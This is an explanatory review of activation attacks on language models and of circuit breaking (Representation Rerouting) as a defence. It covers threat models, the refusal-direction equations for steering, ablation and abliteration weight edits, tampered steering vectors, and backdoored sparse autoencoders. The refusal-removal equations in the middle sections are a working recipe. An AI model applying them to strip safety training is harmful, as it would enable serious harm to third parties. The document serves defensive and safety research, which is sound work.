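# Can circuit breaking protect language models against attacks on their internal activations?

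## What an activation attack is and who can carry one out

Companies usually train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm before releasing them. An activation attack bypasses that training by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, without changing the wording of the request. Circuit breaking is a method of training models to withstand such attacks. The question is whether it still works when an attacker who fails with one change to the activations can try another.

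### Activations, weights and refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta that many experiments use, has 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and token an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Since each layer works on the output of the earlier ones, a change halfway up the stack can alter everything the model writes afterward.

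The weights are a separate set of numbers, billions of them in most of these models, that training fixes and that determine what each layer computes. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations are new for every text, so a person can interfere with a model's behaviour by altering its activations without editing its weights. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines activation steering as shifting the residual stream while the model is running, without changing the weights.

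A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and developers then train it to refuse certain requests. The second stage does not delete what the model learned in the first. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes refusal as a behaviour that safety training teaches and that anyone with the public weights can edit after release. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a defence paper from Microsoft, notes that removing refusal leaves much of the underlying capability accessible, which is why attackers do it.

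### Directions and circuits

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a unit vector in that space. If h is the activation and r is the direction, the dot product h · r measures how far the activation extends along r. For some directions, this number tracks something recognisable, such as whether the model is about to refuse. Many models stop refusing once an attacker removes the part of each activation that lies along one such direction, called the refusal direction.

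A circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Its components may be neurons or attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some components write a pattern, called a direction, into the residual stream, and components in later layers read it and use it.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rewired a few neurons by hand so that each one measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction and, when that value is large and positive, adds a strong signal along a second, perpendicular direction. Deleting the second signal from the activations leaves both the neurons and the refusal signal they measure in place.

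An attacker does not have to understand a circuit to disrupt it, because finding a direction in activation space takes little more than averaging activations. Despite its name, circuit breaking also operates on activations. It trains the model so that its processing breaks down once it starts to produce harmful content. The main version, Representation Rerouting, does this by pushing activations on harmful text away from their original direction.

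### Who can reach the activations

Somebody who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer can read and change every activation. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a defence paper from J.P. Morgan Chase, assumes an attacker with the open weights, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time offline. Muhamed and colleagues also assume the attacker knows which defence the developer used, and so can study the defended model and adjust to it (an adaptive attack). This attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is otherwise as competent as before.

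The defender's position is much weaker. Brugere and colleagues let the defender act only once, before release. Russinovich points out that released weights send no data back to the developer, who therefore does not learn of an attack and has no account to suspend. The undefended version must also not be public, or the attacker can simply download that instead. Russinovich says that a public undefended version voids his defence, and Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker never had the original. Their experiments use well-known public models as stand-ins, so the results bear on what a developer could do with a first release but do not help protect models already in circulation.

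After a model is released, its developer or a hosting site can still look for altered copies. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a check that uses activations to detect tampering with a model's safety training. The check runs inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and a platform could use it to screen uploads. It does not help with copies that run on private machines.

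An attacker who controls the serving software has narrower access. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in, meant for research and customisation, that changes activations at chosen layers while the model writes, with settings that can differ between requests. An intruder on the server could do the same without users seeing any sign of it. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where this might happen: compromised inference infrastructure, debugging environments that expose internal states, the software that stores a model's intermediate results, and third-party components. The study tested four copies of a model that pass internal states to one another instead of written messages. The attacker knew how the system was laid out and could alter those states, but could not change the prompts, the weights or the final answer. In the most damaging case,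 accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 87% to under 3%. The attack aimed to cause wrong answers, and the study does not cover harmful compliance, so it is evidence of what this access can do to a model's output more than of whether it can overcome refusal. The defender still owns the machine and can restrict who may change activations, log the changes and shut the service down.

Some attackers have no access to the server and instead supply a component that someone else installs. People share steering vectors and the data for computing them, much as programmers share code libraries. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) audited eight libraries and platforms that handle this material and found no digital signatures or hash checks to verify files. It also found that plug-ins were allowed to read and write the residual stream at any layer, with no monitoring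 of what they did while running. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) tested whether tampered vectors weaken refusal. Two open models complied with 20 to 55% of harmful requests when using tampered vectors, compared with less than 11% in seven of eight comparisons when using the untampered versions.

The supplier works under tighter limits than someone who holds the weights. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes these limits for a tampered sparse autoencoder, a component that researchers insert into a model to break its activations down into readable features. The attacker knows the target model and trains the component against it, but cannot change the model's weights or the victim's code and has no access after installation. The test payload was a harmless line of program code, and several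 standard quality measures for the component shifted only slightly, so a buyer who checks the component on its own may find nothing wrong. Defences have more options here because the victim controls everything except that component. Aidakhmetov and colleagues closed about 82% of the gap between tampered and honest vectors by removing the part that lay along the refusal direction. Yan and colleagues cut the success of their own test attack by 80% with a filter that runs alongside the model, though under a single configuration.

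An ordinary user of a hosted model can only send text. Every prompt changes the activations, but the user cannot set them to chosen values and usually knows neither the weights nor the activations. The host can also use input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access, which Brugere and colleagues list as tools that the developer of an open model gives up on release. Some hosts do allow more than text. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a research service that runs large open models on shared hardware and lets remote users work with the models' internals. A hosted model's protection from activation attacks therefore depends on the interface its host chooses to offer, and the model loses that protection entirely if its weights leak.

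### Activation changes, weight edits and fine-tuning

A person who holds the weights can remove refusal in three ways, and a defence against one need not help against the others.

Changing activations at run time does not change the model's stored weights. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) test attackers who work this way in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. These attackers do not alter the training either, and only run their own code around the model. The model refuses again when that code stops running.

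Abliteration makes the same removal permanent. The attacker still finds the refusal direction by measuring activations, but then edits the weights that write to the residual stream so that their output has no component along that direction. Anyone can copy the edited model file and run it with standard software. Agnihotri and colleagues also use "abliteration" for the run-time version. Both methods depend on finding a direction in the activations, so a defence that makes that direction harder to find can in principle hinder both.

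Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples until it complies. The attacker doesn't need to find a direction in the model's activations, because training finds the necessary changes to the weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified models by Bahrad Sokhansanj, cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat with its own defences and leave it out of their tests. A good result against abliteration therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from an attacker who has the weights, since that attacker could fine-tune it instead.

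### How common refusal-removed models are

The same survey by Sokhansanj, published in the journal *Future Internet* in October 2025, counted 8,608 repositories of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. He searched for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", stopped collecting on 9 September 2025, and filtered the results. The remaining repositories came from 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million recorded downloads. The site held over two million models at the time, and one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

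The number is a count of search results, and because "roleplay" was one of the search terms, it may include many models that had no safety training removed. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. That is good evidence that the label usually reflects a real difference in behavior, although he chose the 20 to cover the main model families rather than at random.

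A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates original models from copies. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs found 17,727 candidates by searching for keywords and checking the accounts of known producers, then had GPT-5 sort them into categories. That left 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety training: 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and a remainder of merged models and training datasets. No human checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The account with the most repositories in Sokhansanj's data (1,593) is one that 10a Labs identifies as a repackager, so Sokhansanj's total of 8,608 must include many duplicates. Several thousand distinct models is a fairer estimate than ten thousand or more.

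Releases have sped up since an automated abliteration tool came out in late 2025. 10a Labs estimates that producers released about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards, and that the tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Russinovich observes that abliterated versions of practically every popular model appear within days of its release. According to 10a Labs, taking them down achieves little because copies survive under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

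These counts measure how many people want models without refusal and how easily they get them. Much of the recent supply comes from edits that start by measuring activations. The counts can't include run-time activation attacks, because those produce no file to upload.

### Attack success rate and the judge

Nearly every experiment on these attacks reports an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model complied with. This rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for the same model without the attack, which is seldom zero. For example, it was 19.2% for Sokhansanj's unmodified models.

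Researchers often have thousands of answers to check, so they normally use a judge, a second model that reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer complies. Judges differ a good deal in how closely they match human labels. Young cites earlier work that measured this with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37, a purpose-built classifier called WildGuard scored 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges scored about 0.81. Sokhansanj tested five general-purpose models on 300 answers he had labelled himself, and they agreed with him on whether an answer complied between 68.3% and 99.7% of the time. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation with human verdicts of about 0.98 for their best judge and 0.79 and 0.75 for the next two. However, they used only ten prompts on 20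 systems and compared total scores for each system, which can match even when verdicts on individual answers differ. A gap of a few percentage points between two studies with different judges may come from the judges alone.

A model can also get a low rate because it has stopped giving usable answers to anything, as Brugere and colleagues warn. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used a majority vote of three judges, and told them to mark looping, incoherent or off-topic answers as safe. That is sensible for measuring an attack, since gibberish is no use to an attacker, but when evaluating a defence it makes a broken model look very safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore measure coherence, general knowledge and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) alongside harm.

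Russinovich's defence lets the attack make the model comply, but trains the model to give confident answers that contain a critical mistake. A judge that checks only for compliance would make the opposite error and score every such answer as a successful attack.

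## How changing activations switches refusal off

To stop a model from refusing by changing its activations, an attacker needs a direction that tracks refusal and a rule for changing activations along it. Each can be written as one equation, and a third equation converts the change into a permanent edit of the weights.

### Estimating the refusal direction

The usual estimate compares two averages. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and take the difference in means:

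d = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector r, the refusal direction. The length of d measures how far apart the two groups are. Averaging works because differences between individual prompts, such as subject and phrasing, tend to cancel out, while consistent differences between the two groups remain.

However, the harmful prompts ask for something dangerous and the model also refuses them, so the estimate can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, instead grouped prompts by whether the model had refused them. This grouping is more closely tied to refusal, but it probably overlaps a good deal with the first because a model with safety training refuses mostly harmful prompts.

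### Steering and directional ablation

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to an activation h:

h′ = h + a·r

A positive a pushes the model toward refusing and a negative a pushes it away. Directional ablation first measures how far h extends along r and then subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the refusal direction were r = (1, 0). Then h · r = 3, and ablation subtracts 3r to give (0, 4). Steering with a = −2 subtracts 2r to give (1, 4), which leaves a third of the refusal signal.

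Subtracting a fixed amount can remove too little or too much, because activations differ between prompts. Subtracting 2r from an activation that extends 5 along r leaves 3, which may be enough for the model to refuse. If the activation extends only 1 along r, the same subtraction takes it to −1, further than the attacker needed to go. Ablation gives 0 along r in both cases and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Some steering methods also measure the activation before deciding how much to add. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used one to make models write in a particular format. It adds whatever amount brings the activation to a chosen target along the direction.

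Ablation sets an activation's component along r to exactly zero, but harmless prompts may have a nonzero average along r, in which case an ablated activation doesn't quite match a harmless one. If an attacker steers at only one layer, later layers can write the refusal signal back into the residual stream, whereas ablation at every layer removes it each time it reappears.

### Why editing the weights has the same effect

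Call a layer's addition to the residual stream Wt, where t is what the layer has computed and W is the weight matrix that writes the result to the stream. The activation after the layer is h + Wt, and ablating it gives

(h + Wt) − r(r · (h + Wt)) = [h − r(r · h)] + [Wt − r(r · Wt)]

If the attacker has already ablated at every earlier point, h has no component along r, and the first bracket is simply h. The second bracket is what the layer would have written with a different matrix:

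W′ = W − r rᵀW

Here r rᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying along r. An attacker can therefore replace W with W′ instead of editing the activations. In the two-number example, suppose the stream holds (0, 4) and the layer adds (2, 1). The sum is (2, 5), which ablation changes to (0, 5). With the edited weights, the layer adds (0, 1) instead, and the sum is again (0, 5).

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proved this equivalence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It requires the same edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that turns tokens into the first activations, because any unedited matrix could restore the signal. A success rate measured with run-time ablation is then also the success rate of the edited model.

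### The single-direction result

The claim that one direction controls refusal also comes from that paper. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they selected one difference-in-means vector and ran two tests.

In the first test, they ablated the direction while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. In the second test, they added the vector while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

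The second test, adding the vector, matters because ablation alone might stop refusals by damaging something else that refusal depends on. Adding the vector produces refusals where there were none, so later layers must be responding to the signal itself.

Arditi and colleagues also tested the weight-edited versions of six of the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts ahead of a conversation.

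| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On Qwen 7B, this single edit did as well as an attack that searches for a new adversarial text for each request (79.5%). The Llama 2 results depend heavily on the system prompt. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content and Qwen's does not, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the edited Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of the requests when given Llama 2's prompt. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the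 edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. So with a suitable system prompt, Llama 2 can still decline many requests without its refusal direction. This is little help against an attacker who holds the weights, because they can leave out the system prompt, so the last column applies to them.

The edit did little harm to general ability. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and for 11 of the 13 models every change was within the margin of error. The exceptions were Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 points on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), and Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on grade-school mathematics. All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues do not find this drop surprising, because the test's questions cover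 conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse. The harm was small partly because they rejected candidate directions whose removal noticeably changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, but an attacker can do the same.

Coalson and Hong (2026) later repeated the ablation result on newer models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They ablated the difference-in-means direction in four undefended models and tested them on 200 harmful prompts. Ablation raised the attack success rate from 2.5% to 92.0% on Llama-3 8B, from 2.0% to 91.0% on Gemma-2 2B, from 1.0% to 66.5% on Llama-2 7B, and from 1.5% to 60.0% on Gemma-2 9B.

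Agnihotri and colleagues report an exception. In their tests, GLM-4 and Llama-3.3 refused fewer harmful requests after ablation, but Qwen3 did not. As they describe the method, they subtracted each group's average from its activations and then took the direction along which the remainder varied most. Subtracting the averages removes the difference that the usual difference-in-means estimate relies on, so Qwen3 may have kept refusing because the attack removed the wrong direction.

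It isn't obvious why refusals about fraud, weapons and harassment should share a direction at all. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the overlap to the examples that models learn from, in which refusals tend to open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Each training example pushes the model's last activation toward the vector for the first token of the desired reply. If that token is always the same, all the pushes have a large part in common. Labunets measures the spread of the opening tokens with a quantity called stable rank, which here works out as

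stable rank = 1 / (share of examples that begin with the most common token)

This measure equals 1 when every refusal starts identically and 4 when four openings are equally common. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, refusal activations were less concentrated and ablation attacks were weaker when openings were more varied. This is a plausible partial explanation, but the evidence comes from one model much smaller than most of those Arditi and colleagues tested.

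Arditi and colleagues present their finding as an existence proof that each model has at least one direction that can be used to switch refusal off. They acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, and that the vector might represent something like harm or danger. The result doesn't rule out other directions that work as well, and later researchers have found some.

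### Prompt jailbreaks and the refusal direction

A prompt jailbreak is a request worded so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The wording may change the model's activations much as ablation does.

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that stops a model from refusing when someone appends it to a request. They tested it on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. With a random suffix of the same length, the activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix reduced that alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal signal normally attend to the harmful instruction. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself, so they wrote much less along the refusal direction.

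Coalson and Hong extended the comparison to six kinds of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes, prompts that another model refines by trial and error, persuasive rewordings and requests with their word order reversed. They measured the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction, averaged across layers. The jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most cases, by up to 83% compared with the plain harmful prompts.

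So attacks that look very different tend to have a similar effect inside the model, as one would expect if they worked by suppressing the refusal signal. But the measurement is a correlation, and the lower signal could be a by-product of whatever made the model comply. Cosine similarity can also fall because the rest of the activation has grown, since it divides h · r by the length of h. In the two-number example, (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.60 with r, while (5, 12) has a cosine of only 0.38 even though it extends further along r. Jailbreak prompts add a lot of text to a request, which could cause some of the drop in this way.

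Coalson and Hong ran one causal check, on a version of Gemma-2 9B with extra refusal training. The reversed-word-order attack succeeded against it 82% of the time and cut activation along its refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction while the model was writing, the success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%, so not just any disturbance of that size brings refusal back. But the check can't fully settle whether the attack worked by suppressing the refusal direction, because adding that direction makes models refuse even questions about yoga. Restoring it might therefore bring refusal back however the jailbreak had worked.

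*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness signal appears at the end of the instruction, and the refusal signal appears a few tokens later. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so a defence that reads the harmfulness signal might still work.

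### How harmless steering weakens safety

Developers also steer models, for example to make replies more helpful or keep them in a set format. Several studies find that this often weakens refusal unintentionally.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé of the University of Maryland, tested steering as a way to reduce over-refusal. The researchers applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and set up each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. This largely worked on ordinary harmful requests, where safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by between −0.10 and +0.05. But when the researchers put jailbreak text in front of the requests, steering lowered safety in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30. Tests on plain harmful requests alone would have missed nearly all of this loss. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, going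 from 0.55 without steering to between 0.25 and 0.36 with it.

Their explanation is that jailbreak text moves the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, so a steering vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests does the same for the disguised harmful ones.

Xiong and colleagues steered models toward compliance, which is at least related to refusal, and also toward replying in JSON, a structured data format with no obvious connection to safety. They derived the JSON vector entirely from benign prompts, and it worked as intended, raising the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on Llama-2 7B, for example. However, both kinds of steering made jailbreaks more effective on all three models tested, in some cases bringing success rates close to 99%. The attackers could only send prompts and had no access to the steering. Xiong and colleagues found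 that steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal would normally begin, and a model that has started to answer tends to continue.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which steering vectors are dangerous. They steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. On plain harmful prompts, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points for some traits and lowered it by as much as 50 for others. The meaning of the trait predicted the effect poorly, since steering toward coordinating with other AIs made models safer. The vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction r was a much better predictor. In five of the six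 models, its correlation with the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks easier. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relation.

Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which reduced the vectors' effect on safety. This is good evidence that the overlap causes much of the harm, and it suggests a simple precaution for developers who steer models. The precaution is incomplete, though, because one of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested already makes its vector perpendicular to the refusal direction, and it still lowered safety by 0.09 to 0.25 under jailbreaks.

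Xiong and colleagues cite a finding from *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025) that steering can break safety even along random directions. This is harder to explain by overlap with the refusal direction, r, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity with r of only about 0.016 in size. Either a large enough push disturbs refusal indirectly, or refusal depends on more than r. In both cases, a defence that protects only r would leave the model open to steering along other directions.

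### The cost of strong interventions

An attacker can't keep increasing the change to the activations without risking damage to the model's other abilities. Later layers use the residual stream for grammar, facts and reasoning as well as refusal, and they learned to process activations within a certain range. Subtracting 20r from (3, 4) gives (−17, 4), which may be far outside that range. Ablation largely avoids this problem because it subtracts only the activation's existing component along r. Arditi and colleagues measured how well altered models predicted ordinary text, and their results suggest that ablation harms the model less than adding vectors does.

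Goyal and Daumé provide the clearest example of the damage. One of their methods learns its vector by directly optimising for compliant answers. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33%, and on grade-school mathematics from 19% to 2%. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is and rises as writing becomes less fluent, went from about 4 to about 16.

By the safety scores alone, this looked like one of the better results. The steered model scored 0.05 higher than the original on plain harmful requests and lost only 0.05 under jailbreaks, the smallest loss in the study. Part of the reason may be that garbled text is scored as safe. But garbled text is not a successful attack, and a defence deserves some credit if it leaves an attacker with no intervention that both stops refusal and keeps the answers usable. Li and colleagues had their judge sort answers into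 safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible, so incomprehensible answers counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

A model can comply fluently with a harmful request without giving the attacker anything useful. Arditi and colleagues scored each answer twice, once for refusal phrases and once with a classifier that looks for harmful content. When they asked an edited Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, the usual ingredients of a bath bomb. The answer counted as a successful bypass of refusal because it contained no refusal phrases, but the classifier marked it as safe.

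## How circuit breaking works and what its authors found

Researchers have used the name "circuit breaking" for two methods. The first, from 2023, removes selected connections between a model's components. The second, from 2024, retrains the model to change its activations on harmful text. People now usually mean the second method.

### Cutting connections

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, from continuing toxic text with more toxic text. They represented the model as a graph whose 158 nodes are its input, its output, its attention heads and its MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time). The graph has 11,611 edges, one from each node to every later node that receives its output. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a later component receives a sum with one term from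 each earlier component. Cutting an edge replaces one term in the sum that one component receives, while every other later component still receives the original term.

To choose which edges to cut, they gave each one a weight w between 0 and 1. The component at the receiving end then gets

w·v + (1 − w)·m

where v is the real output of the sending component and m is a stand-in, either zero or that component's average output. A weight of 1 leaves the edge intact and a weight of 0 cuts it. They trained all the weights together to minimise

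(error on ordinary text) − a·(error on toxic text) + b·(number of edges cut)

"Error" measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The second term rewards bad predictions on toxic text, and the third keeps the number of cuts small. At the end, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1.

With zero as the stand-in, the search cut 12 edges. The average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts, scored from 0 to 1 by a classifier, fell from about 0.46 to 0.33. On the prompts that had originally produced the most toxic continuations, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.57. Error on ordinary text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28. With average outputs as the stand-in, the search cut 84 edges, and the two toxicity scores fell to 0.28 and 0.44.

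The cuts were precise, but Li, Davies and Nadeau acknowledge that some toxicity remained. Ordinary fine-tuning toward the same goal nearly eliminated it, with an average toxicity score of 0.009, but did more damage to the model. On ordinary text that followed a toxic passage, the fine-tuned model's error rose from 4.6 to 7.4, while the error of the model with 12 cuts stayed at 4.6.

Even this literal version does not require a full map of the circuit. Circuit research usually looks for a set of connections that is enough to produce a behaviour, but Li, Davies and Nadeau looked for a set whose removal stops it. They did not test the resulting model against an attacker.

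### Representation Rerouting and the word "circuit"

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breaking in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, a paper from the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. They cite the edge-cutting work as evidence that removing harmful circuits piece by piece is not enough. Their method, Representation Rerouting (RR), leaves every connection in place.

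RR grew out of an unlearning method called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed RMU to make models lose hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It fine-tunes a model to minimise two terms:

‖h′ − c·u‖² on hazardous text, plus a multiple of ‖h′ − h‖² on harmless text

In both terms, h is the original model's activation at a chosen layer, h′ is the new model's activation at the same place, and the double bars mean length. The developer picks u, a vector of length 1, at random before training and keeps it fixed. The number c is large. Training therefore pushes all activations on hazardous text toward one arbitrary, distant point and keeps the others where they were. The LessWrong post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes the intended effect on hazardous text as scrambling.

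Li, Pan and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing such enlarged activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* offers a theoretical explanation, in which pushing a middle layer's activations toward a random target makes the model less confident in each next token, so it writes wrong answers or nonsense.

Zou and colleagues kept the two-part design but changed the target for the harmful activations. They also broadened the method's aim from a few fields of knowledge to harmful answers in general.

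RR is "circuit-level" only in a loose sense. The training compares whole activation vectors from the original and retrained models, and an optimiser changes whichever weights reduce the loss. The developer doesn't identify which heads, neurons or connections produce harmful text, so "activation-level retraining" would describe the method better. The name is an electrical metaphor, and the appendix on Zou and colleagues' project page still uses an older term, "short circuiting".

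Circuit breaking does not require locating the circuits that produce harmful text, which is an advantage. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), which locates the circuits behind a model's policies, warns auditors against assuming that the relevant attention heads stay in the same place from one generation of models to the next. A defence that depended on their location would need to find them again in each model. The drawback is that nobody can point to a cut connection and conclude that it no longer carries the behaviour. The components that write harmful text may still be there, so only testing can show whether an attacker can use them again.

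### Training step by step

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies the original activations, and the other changes.

The developer first assembles a harmful dataset, which Zou and colleagues call the Circuit Breaker Set. They had a model without refusal training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then discarded any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. When a model that already refuses, such as Llama-3, processes a harmful request, its activations may reflect refusing, and training would then reroute the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers, so that the activations would be those of a model whose refusal had already failed. In a test on Llama-3, adding text of this kind lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

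The second dataset, the retain set, contains text on which the model should behave as before. It includes ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3 it also includes refusals of harmful requests, so that the model keeps refusing them. Without those refusals, the attack success rate fell further, to 0.6%, but the model's general ability declined.

Zou and colleagues keep the model's original weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter. The adapter adds to each weight matrix the product of two much smaller matrices, one tall and narrow and the other short and wide. A full change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. If the tall matrix has, for instance, 16 columns and the wide one has 16 rows, the adapter has about 131,000. This limits how much training can change the model, and they found that it made training more stable and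 preserved more of the model's existing behaviour. They put adapters in all layers up to layer 20.

They measure the losses at layers 10 and 20, about a third and two-thirds of the way up the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

ReLU(cosine(h, h′))

where h is the frozen copy's activation, h′ is the new one at the same layer and token, and ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On text from the retain set, the loss is the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance between the two activations, ‖h − h′‖.

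The two-number example from the previous section shows what the rerouting loss rewards. Let the original activation on a harmful text be (3, 4), which has length 5.

- If the new activation is (3, 3), the dot product is 21 and the cosine is 21 / (5 × 4.24), or about 0.99. The loss is nearly at its maximum of 1.
- If the new activation is (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine and the loss are both 0. The two activations are perpendicular.
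- Doubling the original to (6, 8) changes nothing, because the cosine depends only on direction and remains 1.
- Reversing it to (−3, −4) gives a cosine of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The optimiser has no reason to go past perpendicular.

The retain loss depends on changes in an activation's length as well as its direction. If an activation on harmless text were (3, 4), moving it to (3, 3) would give a loss of 1, and moving it to (4, −3) would give one of about 7.1.

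Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights shift as it proceeds. At step t out of T, they are

rerouting weight = α(1 − t/2T)

retain weight = α·t/2T

For Llama-3, α is 10 and T is 150, so the rerouting weight starts near 10 and the retain weight near 0. At step 75 they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at step 150 both are 5. The early steps therefore mostly disrupt the model's processing of harmful text, while later steps do more to repair the side effects on everything else. The process took 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, far less computation than training a model requires.

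Unlike RMU, RR does not give harmful activations a fixed destination. In two dimensions, only two directions are perpendicular to (3, 4), but in a 4,096-dimensional space, the vectors perpendicular to an activation form a 4,095-dimensional subspace, and the loss is the same for all of them. Unlike ablation, RR changes the activation as a whole and doesn't require it to lose any particular component. If the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), rerouting (3, 4) to (4, −3) increases the component along r from 3 to 4.

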